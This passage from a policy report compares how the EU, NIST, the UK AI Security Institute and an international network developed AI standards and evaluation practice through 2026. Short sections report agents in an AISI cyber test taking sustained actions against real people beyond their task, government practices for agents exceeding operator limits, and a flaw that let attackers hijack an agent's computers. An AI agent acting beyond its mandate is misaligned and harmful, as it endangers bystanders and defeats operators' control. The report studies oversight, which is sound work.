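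The regulation also calls on the Commission to request documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and sector-specific product laws together. These documents are supposed to build on the harmonised standards for the AI Act, most of which do not exist yet.

### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies use as the basis for many different products. The Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026. It pointed providers to a code of practice instead.

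The Commission's AI Office invited people to help draft the code of practice on 30 July 2024, and work began with a plenary meeting that September. Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the AI Office to chair four working groups, wrote the text. More than 1,000 participants, including model developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The chairs decided what to change, and nobody voted on the text. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

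The Code was also late, by ten weeks, against the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. But the chairs finished it before the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August, so companies still had guidance when they needed it.

More than twenty companies had signed the Code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they do.

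The appointed experts and the standards committees could both first work from the published Act on 12 July 2024, so that date is a reasonable starting point for comparing their speed. The Code took 12 months from then, EN 18286 took exactly 24, and most of the other requested standards will take at least 30. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that appointed experts are simply much faster than committees.

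But the two tasks were very different. The Code applies to a fairly small number of model providers, and several of the largest had already published frontier safety frameworks that the chairs could draw on. JTC 21 had to write for many kinds of companies, including small firms with no compliance department, whose products ranged from medical devices to recruitment software. It also had to cover ten subjects in documents that fit together.

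The Code also has less legal force. The European Commission describes codes and harmonised standards as similar practical tools, but only standards bring a presumption of conformity. To help demonstrate compliance, providers can rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, but they still bear the burden of proof. The Digital Omnibus confirmed the codes' "limited legal effect" and removed the Commission's power to approve them through a binding act. People probably argue less about a code's wording because it has less legal effect.

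Drafting the Code without a consensus rule must also have saved time. When participants disagreed, the chairs could choose a wording and move on, and a company that disliked the result could decline to sign. A dissatisfied member of JTC 21 has reason to keep objecting, because an approved standard becomes the national standard in every member country. The Code's method postponed part of the disagreement until the signing stage, when Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only part of the Code.

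The comparison therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a small appointed group can write usable guidance for a few large companies in about a year. It is unknown whether the same method could have produced ten sets of requirements for high-risk systems. The October 2025 measures partly tested the method, because they also had a small group do the drafting and left most other experts to comment. The results so far are not encouraging, although the measures came late and kept the national vote at the enquiry stage.

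### Why the standards were late

The history of EN 18286 gives some idea of how long each stage took. The Commission made its request in May 2023, and the committee approved the project 17 months later, in October 2024, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Drafting took another 12 months, the enquiry three, and the revision and second vote just under six. The Commission then took three months to cite the standard.

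The long gap at the start suggests that a large part of the problem was that the Commission made its request too early, more than a year before the law was final. Lawmakers could still change the requirements during that time, so committee members had good reason not to settle on a text. Their deadline did not change when the law was finalized. They may also have spent some of the 17 months finding out whether ISO/IEC 42001 would be sufficient.

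Consensus rules are the most popular explanation for the delay, and they clearly played a part. Experts filed more than 400 requests to reconsider decisions on the risk management draft alone, and national members rejected the first draft to reach them, EN 18286. But that rejection can account for at most six of the 38 months between the request and publication. Even without any formal voting, the standard would have missed the original deadline by a wide margin. Consensus rules may have caused more of the delay than this suggests, since much of the year of drafting must have been spent reaching agreement within the working group.

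Commission representatives told the Copenhagen meeting that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The Commission has some interest in this explanation, since it draws attention away from its own timetable, but the evidence broadly supports it. Around 200 people had registered for that meeting, but few members of a large committee do the actual writing. The group working on datasets was still appealing for contributions in December 2025, and the decision to give six drafts to "already-active experts" also suggests a shortage of drafters.

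The number of subjects made the shortage worse, because ten subjects needed ten sets of drafters, often at the same time, and each group had to keep its terms and requirements consistent with the others'. The enquiry draft of prEN 18286 referred readers to the risk management standard for more on fundamental rights while that standard was still a working draft. JTC 21 eventually set up a forum to find gaps and contradictions between its documents.

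The effect of novelty on the delay is harder to assess. Smith points out that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. The order of the drafts fits this well, since quality management, where the committee could draw on decades of practice under ISO 9001, came first, and bias and datasets are among the last. Yet even quality management, the most familiar subject, took more than three years, so novelty seems to explain the differences in timing between the standards better than the delay they share.

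Late standards are also common in EU product law. Smith cites the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, for which harmonised standards arrived only in 2025, after nearly all manufacturers had had to plan for expensive outside assessments. The revision of a European cement standard has been under way for over a decade, though cement is far less novel than AI.

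## NIST: voluntary guidance from a government laboratory

NIST staff write each document, invite public comment and decide what to change without putting it to a vote, much as the appointed chairs did for the EU's code of practice. NIST finished its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, in less than half the time SC 42 took for ISO/IEC 42001. But its guidelines on the misuse of advanced models have not moved past the draft stage since January 2025, when the presidency changed hands, and the White House has since told NIST to rewrite parts of the framework.

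### From instruction to final text

A NIST project often begins with an instruction in a statute or executive order, though NIST also starts projects itself. Staff then usually publish a request for information, a list of questions that anyone may answer. They hold workshops and may circulate a concept paper or an outline before writing a full draft. A large project can go through a preliminary draft, an initial public draft and a second public draft before the final text.

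Comment periods vary widely. In December 2025, NIST allowed 45 days for comments on the preliminary draft of a profile on AI and cybersecurity, according to the National Law Review. The comment period for a draft on attacks against AI agents, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November, is 39 days, less than half as long as the uplift draft's.

Taking part is easier at NIST than at ISO because anyone can comment without joining a national delegation. But commenters have no vote and no formal appeal, and NIST, unlike an ISO committee, does not have to respond to each comment. On the web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST describes the process behind the document as "consensus-driven", using the word more loosely than ISO does.

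### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress asked for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The Act gave NIST two years to produce it. NIST published its request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December, and full drafts in March and August 2022. It also held three workshops before releasing the final text on 26 January 2023.

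By the first measure, NIST's framework took 18 months from the request for information, or almost 25 from the date of the law. NIST missed the statutory deadline by less than a month. ISO/IEC 42001, a reasonable comparison because it also covers how an organisation should manage AI risks, took 38 months. Part of the difference is that auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, so its drafters had to argue over what counts as a requirement, while NIST's framework contains only suggestions.

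The generative AI profile, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content, took even less time. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to write it, and NIST published it on the last of those days, 26 July 2024. Counting from June 2023, when NIST set up a public working group on generative AI, the profile took 13 months.

It is harder to tell when companies began using the framework, because no federal law requires private companies to follow it and NIST issues no certificate for it. Some state laws reward its use without requiring it. The best available evidence is what companies publish about their own practice, which is weaker evidence than an outside auditor's certificate. In May 2024, 15 months after the framework was published and 33 months after the request for information, Microsoft described its work on generative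 AI under the framework's four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Other companies may well have started earlier.

At least one large developer has publicly applied the framework, so it counts as adopted, but it is unclear how many organisations use it. NIST collects examples at an online resource centre, but the organisations in them presumably came forward themselves, so the examples cannot show how common use is. IS Partners, a firm that audits companies' compliance, calls the framework "the leading voluntary standard", but it has an interest in the framework's popularity. A survey of randomly chosen companies would be better evidence. A company might say it uses the framework because somebody had read the document once, so the survey would need to ask what staff did differently. Lane's report for NIST is still about how to measure effects of this kind.

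### The AI 800 series

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then a new part of NIST, started a series of documents numbered NIST AI 800. The institute's staff drafted the documents, and NIST published them under its own name.

The first, AI 800-1, concerns "dual-use foundation models", large general models that people could also use to cause serious harm. Executive Order 14110 had also asked for guidelines on these models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute released a first draft in July 2024 and a second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025. Five days later President Trump took office and revoked the order.

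Commenters influenced the text. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) reports that the second draft drew on feedback from more than 70 experts. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and researchers that favours open models, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stricter regulation, also welcomed changes in line with its earlier feedback, including more detail on timelines, in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). Both groups had reason to advertise their influence, but they wanted different things, so the institute does not seem to have simply given way to one side.

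The new administration let the consultation run to its planned end. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* set a deadline of 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* shows that the consultation closed on that date and lists no final text afterwards. Werner's March 2026 update describes the project as active only as of August 2025. By December 2026, almost 21 months had passed since the deadline. AI 800-1 counts as delayed rather than dropped because nobody has announced a decision to abandon it.

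The institute, renamed CAISI, later continued the series. The table includes the November 2026 uplift draft, which belongs to a new numbering series.

| Document | Subject | Kind of text | Latest known stage, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing misuse risk | Practices for developers | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Practices for evaluators | Initial public draft, January 2026 |
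| AI 800-3 | Statistics for evaluating language models | Research report | Published early 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Research report | Published March 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | Practices for evaluators | Initial public draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027 |

All three documents that recommend practices are still drafts, though for AI 800-2 and the uplift draft this may only mean that they are recent. The two finished documents do not provide a set of practices to follow. AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results, and AI 800-4 collects problems in monitoring from workshops and a literature review, according to NIST.

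NIST's document numbering weakly suggests that its misuse guidelines, AI 800-1, will never appear in their old form. NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning used to be AI 100-2, and the edition now out for comment is SP 2400-102. If other documents follow the same pattern, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801, but NIST has given that number to the uplift draft. NIST still addresses misuse through tests of uplift, but it has not finished a document on what a developer should do with the results.

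A shortage of reliable measurements may also have held the series back. CAISI wrote in a post for NIST that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measure, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, agree that "there is no settled science of frontier assessment". For now, they recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on a given day. Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so this is an informed view of how detailed NIST's documents can be at this stage.

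### Zero drafts

NIST has also tried to speed up the formal standards bodies. In March 2025 it launched a pilot project to write "zero drafts", thorough first drafts that it will submit to a standards body as proposals. NIST would gather broad public comment first, so that a committee could start from a developed text. Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that the project responds to stakeholders' complaints that they needed some standards as soon as possible and that the work needed expertise from a much wider range of people.

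The two aims conflict, as Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees found when newcomers reopened settled questions in committee. NIST responds by consulting widely before the formal process starts. People can email a marked-up document, a letter or a list of concerns, or hold a listening session with NIST staff, without having to learn a committee's rules or attend its meetings for years. The drawback is that NIST alone decides what goes into the proposal.

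One of the pilot's drafts covers public documentation of AI models and datasets, and lists fields that a developer should or could fill in. The other covers testing and evaluation. NIST says this draft will offer a general framework and will not focus on specific test methods, so an engineer could not run a test from it alone.

Progress has been slow, although the project is meant to speed up standard-setting. NIST took comments on an outline of the testing draft until 12 September 2025, and on its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) until 17 October. The first full draft, on documentation, came out at the end of July 2026, almost 17 months after the launch, with comments due by 16 September. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST plans to seek more input before it hands over a final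 version. The testing draft was still an outline at that point.

A zero draft can shorten only the drafting stage. Suppose NIST gives the documentation text to ISO in January 2027 and the committee needs no extra drafts. The formal stages would then take 38 to 92 weeks, and the standard would appear between autumn 2027 and autumn 2028. That is 31 to 43 months after the pilot began, about as long as ISO/IEC 42001 took. The new standard would look much faster if the count started when ISO received the text, because that would leave out almost two years of preparation.

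### Security overlays and AI agents

Another NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, builds on rules that organisations already follow. Special Publication (SP) 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, such as access limits and logging, from which US federal agencies must choose for their own systems. An overlay adapts that selection to a particular kind of system. The project's aim is to write overlays for AI, including generative models and agents.

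Overlays could gain influence faster than most guidance because agencies and their contractors already have staff who work from the catalogue. But NIST has been slow to produce them. According to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an unofficial reference page, NIST had not released the overlays for generative AI and agents by May 2026 and had set no date. It does not appear to have finished either by early December. The related cybersecurity profile had not yet reached its initial public draft. NIST discussed the preliminary draft at a workshop in January 2026.

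In February 2026, CAISI launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as running code or using websites, in pursuit of a goal. NIST says the initiative was meant to help agents work securely on a user's behalf and exchange information with one another. Like the zero drafts, it relies on industry and the standards bodies for any formal standard, and it had not led to a finished standard by late 2026.

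NIST moved much faster on incidents involving agents. On 14 May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. Five months later, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, issued ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The practices cover cases in which an agent exceeds its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. They range from technical controls and monitoring to shutting down the agent and notifying the government. Townsend (2026) reported on the practices on 20 October in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

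The agencies labelled the document version 1.0, apparently without issuing a public draft first. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the workshop's report, came out on 2 November, more than two weeks after the practices. The agencies could work quickly partly because they drew heavily on existing cybersecurity guidance. They also expected technical developments to change the details. If the practices turn out badly, a version 2.0 could follow just as quickly. But outsiders had less chance to find mistakes before publication than they did with the framework.

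NIST is returning to an older method of measurement. In July 2026 it announced a programme that grades models on data that NIST keeps private, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Developers cannot train a model on test questions they have never seen, so the scores should be more trustworthy than those from public benchmarks. The programme covers only selected areas and is not itself a norm, but standards with thresholds would need measurements of this kind.

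### What presidential orders changed

Biden's order had set NIST's priorities as well as its deadlines, and Trump replaced it with a different agenda. According to the notice now attached to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. This is a clear case of political leaders choosing what a norm covers. The plan did not claim that the passages were technically wrong or that users had found them unhelpful.

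The plan also asked NIST to lead the science of measuring AI models, and it prompted the workshop on incidents. In its later orders, the administration has combined security with opposition to regulation. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued in June, Trump credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". In August, NIST (2026) joined the Genesis Mission, a presidential programme for AI in science, through its centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure. CAISI's tests focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

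NIST now gives less attention to social harms and more to national security and the adoption of American products. The effect on frontier AI safety is mixed, because the misuse guidelines have stalled while work on uplift and uncontrolled agents has grown.

Executive Order 14434, which gave CAISSI its present name, also changed the term that all federal agencies use for AI. According to the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, existing statutes and documents are unchanged, and the new term for now covers the same technology. The firm warns that federal language could diverge from the language of international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also expects difficulties for companies' governance programmes.

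Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, so a foreign reader of NIST's guidance could easily misunderstand the term "SI agent". If NIST sends its documentation draft to SC 42, the text will have to use the committee's term, "artificial intelligence". Agencies have also applied the order unevenly. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some still used "AI" in early December.

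### Does speed without a vote cost stability?

The history of AI 800-1 and the instruction to rewrite the framework suggest that a government that controls the laboratory can change its topics, wording and unfinished drafts without persuading anyone else. At ISO, the United States would have one vote on removing a passage from a standard. ISO also cancels projects that overrun its time limits, while NIST can leave a draft unfinished indefinitely.

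NIST's finished texts have been more stable than the politics around them. In December 2026 the January 2023 framework was still NIST's official version, including the disputed references. NIST had published no revised draft in the 16 months since the Action Plan, and in April 2026 it began planning a new critical infrastructure profile based on the existing framework. ISO normally reviews a standard within five years, so a version that has lasted almost four years is not unusually short-lived. Companies do face some uncertainty, because they know a revision is coming but not how much it will change.

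NIST's guidance is unstable mainly because NIST depends on a single government. The evidence does not show that working fast made its texts fragile. Executive Order 14110 called for both the generative AI profile and the misuse guidelines. NIST finished the profile six months before the change of administration, and it is still available. The misuse guidelines were still a draft on inauguration day, and a slower process would have left more of NIST's work in draft. Requiring a vote would protect a text only if people outside the US government held enough of the votes.

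## AI safety institutes: norms drawn from testing models

AI safety institutes develop guidance by testing models, whereas NIST usually starts from workshops and written comments. Institute staff ask a developer for access, look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and turn what they learn into methods and advice for others. This gives the institutes direct evidence about frontier AI, which ISO's committees largely lack because several leading developers have stayed away. But institutes can test only the models they are given access to, and in September 2026 Britain's institute lost early access to new American models after the White House intervened.

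### From a test to a shared practice

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. The agreement is voluntary and has no backing in British law. AISI says it cannot test every model, so in its first year it focused on those likely to match or surpass the best existing models in general ability. It argues that state testers add to private testing because they can draw on government expertise in national security.

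After testing a model, AISI can tell the developer what it found so that the developer can fix weaknesses before release. techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported in February 2024 that AISI would withhold its detailed results and methods from the public to prevent manipulation. NIST keeps some test data private for the same reason.

Secrecy makes it hard for a test to become a norm, though, because other evaluators cannot copy a method they cannot see. One compromise is to publish tools and general methods but hold back the most sensitive material. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for this in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED). It wants evaluators to state clearly what a test was for and how they ran it, but to withhold material such as test questions about biological weapons and ways to get round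 a model's safeguards.

AISI's main contribution of this kind is Inspect, an open-source framework for testing language models. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for presenting them to the model and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the test and keeps a log. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States.

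Inspect is software rather than a norm, but evaluators who share a tool tend to record the same things and can rerun each other's tests, which is part of the purpose of a testing standard. Evaluators adopted it without a vote because it saved them work, while SC 42's document on benchmarking and red teaming was still with its editor. This comparison is somewhat generous to AISI, because a standard would also have to settle which tests are good enough, and Inspect leaves that to the user.

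In 2026 AISI published more of its working methods in an Engineering Playbook, which describes the technical systems it had spent two years building and links to the code where it is open. AISI suggests that other organisations could use the playbook's five layers as a plan for "building their own AISI".

AISI's work on misuse safeguards, the measures that stop people from getting harmful help from a model, more closely resembles a conventional norm. Before it was renamed, AISI published a core set of recommended practices for evaluating safeguards, along with a template to help developers apply them. Developers can follow these recommendations without giving AISI access to their models.

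### What AISI has tested, and what developers changed

AISI says that in its first year it reported results on four language models from major companies and carried out several tests before release. It also signed an agreement with the US institute and began joint testing. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In May 2026 a minister told the House of Commons that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they released models, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. The minister's examples included Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed finance ministers. "Engaged" is looser than "tested", and we can't tell from it how long the testers had or how much of each model they saw.

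AISI is large for an organisation of its type. It had more than 30 technical staff early on, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in February 2026 it announced funding for 60 outside projects on AI alignment. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year for AISI.

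Much of what AISI publishes is measurement. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well ahead of that trend. AISI also found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

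Findings like these can change what governments ask for, even though developers don't have to act on them. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister for AI used the result on cyber tasks to explain the government's response to a series of incidents with AI agents.

There is some evidence that the tests led developers to change their products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws in their systems that the British and US institutes had found and the companies had then fixed. One flaw could have let an attacker take over computers that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using, and OpenAI said it fixed this within one business day.

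This is good evidence that testing gets particular faults repaired, but weaker evidence that it establishes a norm, because a company can repair a fault without changing the process that allowed it. Companies also have little reason to announce that they rewrote a general procedure on an institute's advice, so AISI may have more influence than is publicly known. For now, others demonstrably use Inspect, but it is unclear whether developers have adopted AISI's written recommendations.

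The best-documented change of practice is one AISI made to its own tests. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The testers had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI tightened controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. By the start of October it was able to resume most of its work.

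AISI published these changes in the hope that others doing similar work would find them useful. About two months passed between the incident report and a practice that other testers could copy, far less time than any committee in the earlier sections took. The incident slightly weakens AISI's credibility as an adviser on containing agents. However, OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents of their own over the same summer, and an organisation that has had to repair its own controls may give more practical advice than one that has only written about them.

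### The October 2026 list

On 12 October 2026 AISI moved closer to setting standards by publishing *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The paper sets out the technical practices that the institute thinks frontier developers most urgently need, particularly for risks that now arise while a model is still in development. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised in a speech on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems, but AISI was drawing on three years of testing and its staff had presumably started writing before the speech.

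AISI says it does not want to mandate requirements. It hopes to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". If this works, the institute will do the early technical work and a standards body will write the formal text, which is close to what Roberts and Ziosi recommend.

The list names practices that AISI and the industry still have to develop together, so it is closer to a proposal for new work at ISO than to a finished standard. By early December it was less than eight weeks old, so it was too early to expect evidence of adoption.

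### Seventeen days without access

At the beginning of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited set of US organisations. It had not submitted the model to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). AISI still tested OpenAI's most advanced model, Astra, that same week.

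Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the administration wanted to make US systems secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's work on Astra is consistent with that policy only if the US government had already tested the model.

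On 22 September, Anthropic had also launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get access to these either. On the day of the launches, Burnham was in New York, where he met President Trump and gave the speech that promised standards for frontier AI.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had decided to let American developers give AISI early access again. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a sign of a softer US position on international safety work.

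Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from one press report to the other. For Anthropic the gap was longer, about five weeks if it began with Mythos 5.1. Later access cannot fully make up for a missed test, because AISI can still study a model that is already on sale, but the developer can no longer repair it before customers use it.

The request was also part of a broader policy. Over the summer, the Trump administration had banned exports of the previous generation of Mythos after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass its safeguards, and had later lifted the ban. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

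People had mostly worried that a company might refuse to cooperate with AISI. The September episode showed that AISI's access also depends on the companies' own government, since they seem to have withheld their models at its request. An ISO committee would be harder to shut out this way because it works from what its experts already know and doesn't need access to unreleased models, but it also knows much less about the newest ones.

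### The Commons committee's report

In May 2024 the British House of Commons science committee raised concerns about press reports that some developers had not given AISI their models before release, according to Computer Weekly. Wired-Gov reported that the committee wanted the next government to name such developers publicly.

The government's reply went further. According to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*, the government agreed that Britain needed a law for the most powerful models and said it would put the institute on a statutory footing. No such law followed. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister, Clark (2025), stressed in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

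Pressure for a law returned in the autumn of 2026. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a new oversight body "with teeth" to cover the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). On 13 October, two days after news that AISI had regained its access, the Commons business committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then heard from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and AISI (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

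The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026. The report calls AISI's work "invaluable" but points out that the institute is not a regulator. The committee argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI thinks a model is less safe than its developer does.

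The report lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and a power to restrict or stop a release. The first gap is that nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable, and the committee thinks this decision must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. On that view, AISI can supply measurements and methods, but elected politicians should set the thresholds. A norm set this way would have a stronger claim to legitimacy than one AISI wrote alone, though it would take longer.

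A legal right of access to models would solve only part of the problem. The committee accepts that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers. But if the US government forbade a company to hand over its model, the company would probably keep it out of Britain, and AISI still couldn't test it. The legal right would help most when a company preferred not to cooperate.

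Compulsion might also weaken cooperation. The committee credits AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and to the people it can recruit, and wants to protect both. Developers currently have some reason to be open with AISI, because it finds flaws for them and cannot punish them. They might be more guarded with an inspector. This concern is real, but it seems weaker since September 2026, when it became clear that a third party could end that openness.

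Cavanaugh and Camilleri would make AISI less dependent on early access. One of their suggestions is that AISI help define what a testing firm must be able to do before the government will rely on it for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which vouches for the competence of certifiers and laboratories, could then certify the firms that qualify. AISI's methods would gain force through public contracts, without a new duty on developers. AISI would need a wider remit for this, and certified firms would have the same access problem if a developer refused to let them test.

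### The American institute under three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month Britain opened AISI. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the US institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing.

Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, four months before the American one became CAISI. Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, told the Commons science committee that "AI Security Institute" better reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. Both governments dropped the word "safety", but AISI kept its funding and continued to publish, while CAISI has had trouble with both.

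CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is very small for an organisation that has to examine the products of some of the world's richest companies. It has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It still issues guidance, such as the October practices on incidents by NIST, NSA and CISA and the November draft on uplift. But readers cannot check whether the centre's recent tests support this guidance, because it no longer publishes the findings on individual models that should underlie it.

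In November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more support, so at least one company that it tests does not seem to want it weak.

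The report relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and it gives no example of a changed finding. But as long as the centre does not publish its findings, outsiders would have little chance of noticing a change. AISI is not independent of its government either, since it is a directorate of a ministry, but it still publishes results, including an account of its own failed test, which makes interference easier to detect.

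The White House's September request that American tests come first looks odd, because the centre that holds the testing agreements with developers had no permanent director and about an eighth of AISI's budget. Other agencies, such as the NSA, may have done much of the testing. Even so, if the US reviews take long, putting them first could leave AISI too little time to test models before release, without anyone formally refusing it access.

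### The international network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes started work that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

The members began with joint tests, in which institutes ran the same evaluations on the same models and compared the results. They had completed three rounds by the summer of 2025, the third on AI agents. Joint tests show how much a result depends on the tester's choices, such as the wording of a prompt, and so where a common method would help.

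After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name also dropped the word "safety", but it describes the network's work more accurately, because the members were trying to agree on how to measure AI systems, not how safe a system has to be. AISI described the San Diego talks as an effort to build consensus on good evaluation practice.

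The first agreed text was ready in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is mainly for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. The evaluator should first define what the test is meant to find out, then choose benchmarks to match. The guidance then covers the settings and scoring rules that make results comparable, and elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can so that a poor score does not merely reflect a poor prompt. The last part covers running the tests, keeping logs and finding errors, as outlined in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

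This makes it more technically detailed than a management-system standard. A competent engineer could use it to improve a test, although it doesn't set a minimum score for models.

The guidance applies only to existing automated tests with multiple-choice or open-ended questions. It leaves out red teaming, tests of agents and studies of human uplift, and gives no advice on building new tests or interpreting results, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, the Australian government's page on the document. The omitted methods include most of the methods that matter for the gravest risks. AISI's failed test in August, for instance, was a test of agents.

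The document appeared 26 months after governments agreed to form the network and 20 months after the network started. The new institutions are evidently not always fast, and this one may have been slow because ten governments had to agree, a common cause of delay. ISO/IEC 42001 took longer, but it had to satisfy many more countries. Counted from the consensus talks in San Diego, the guidance took seven months. No public record shows when the members decided to write it, so any of these figures could be misleading.

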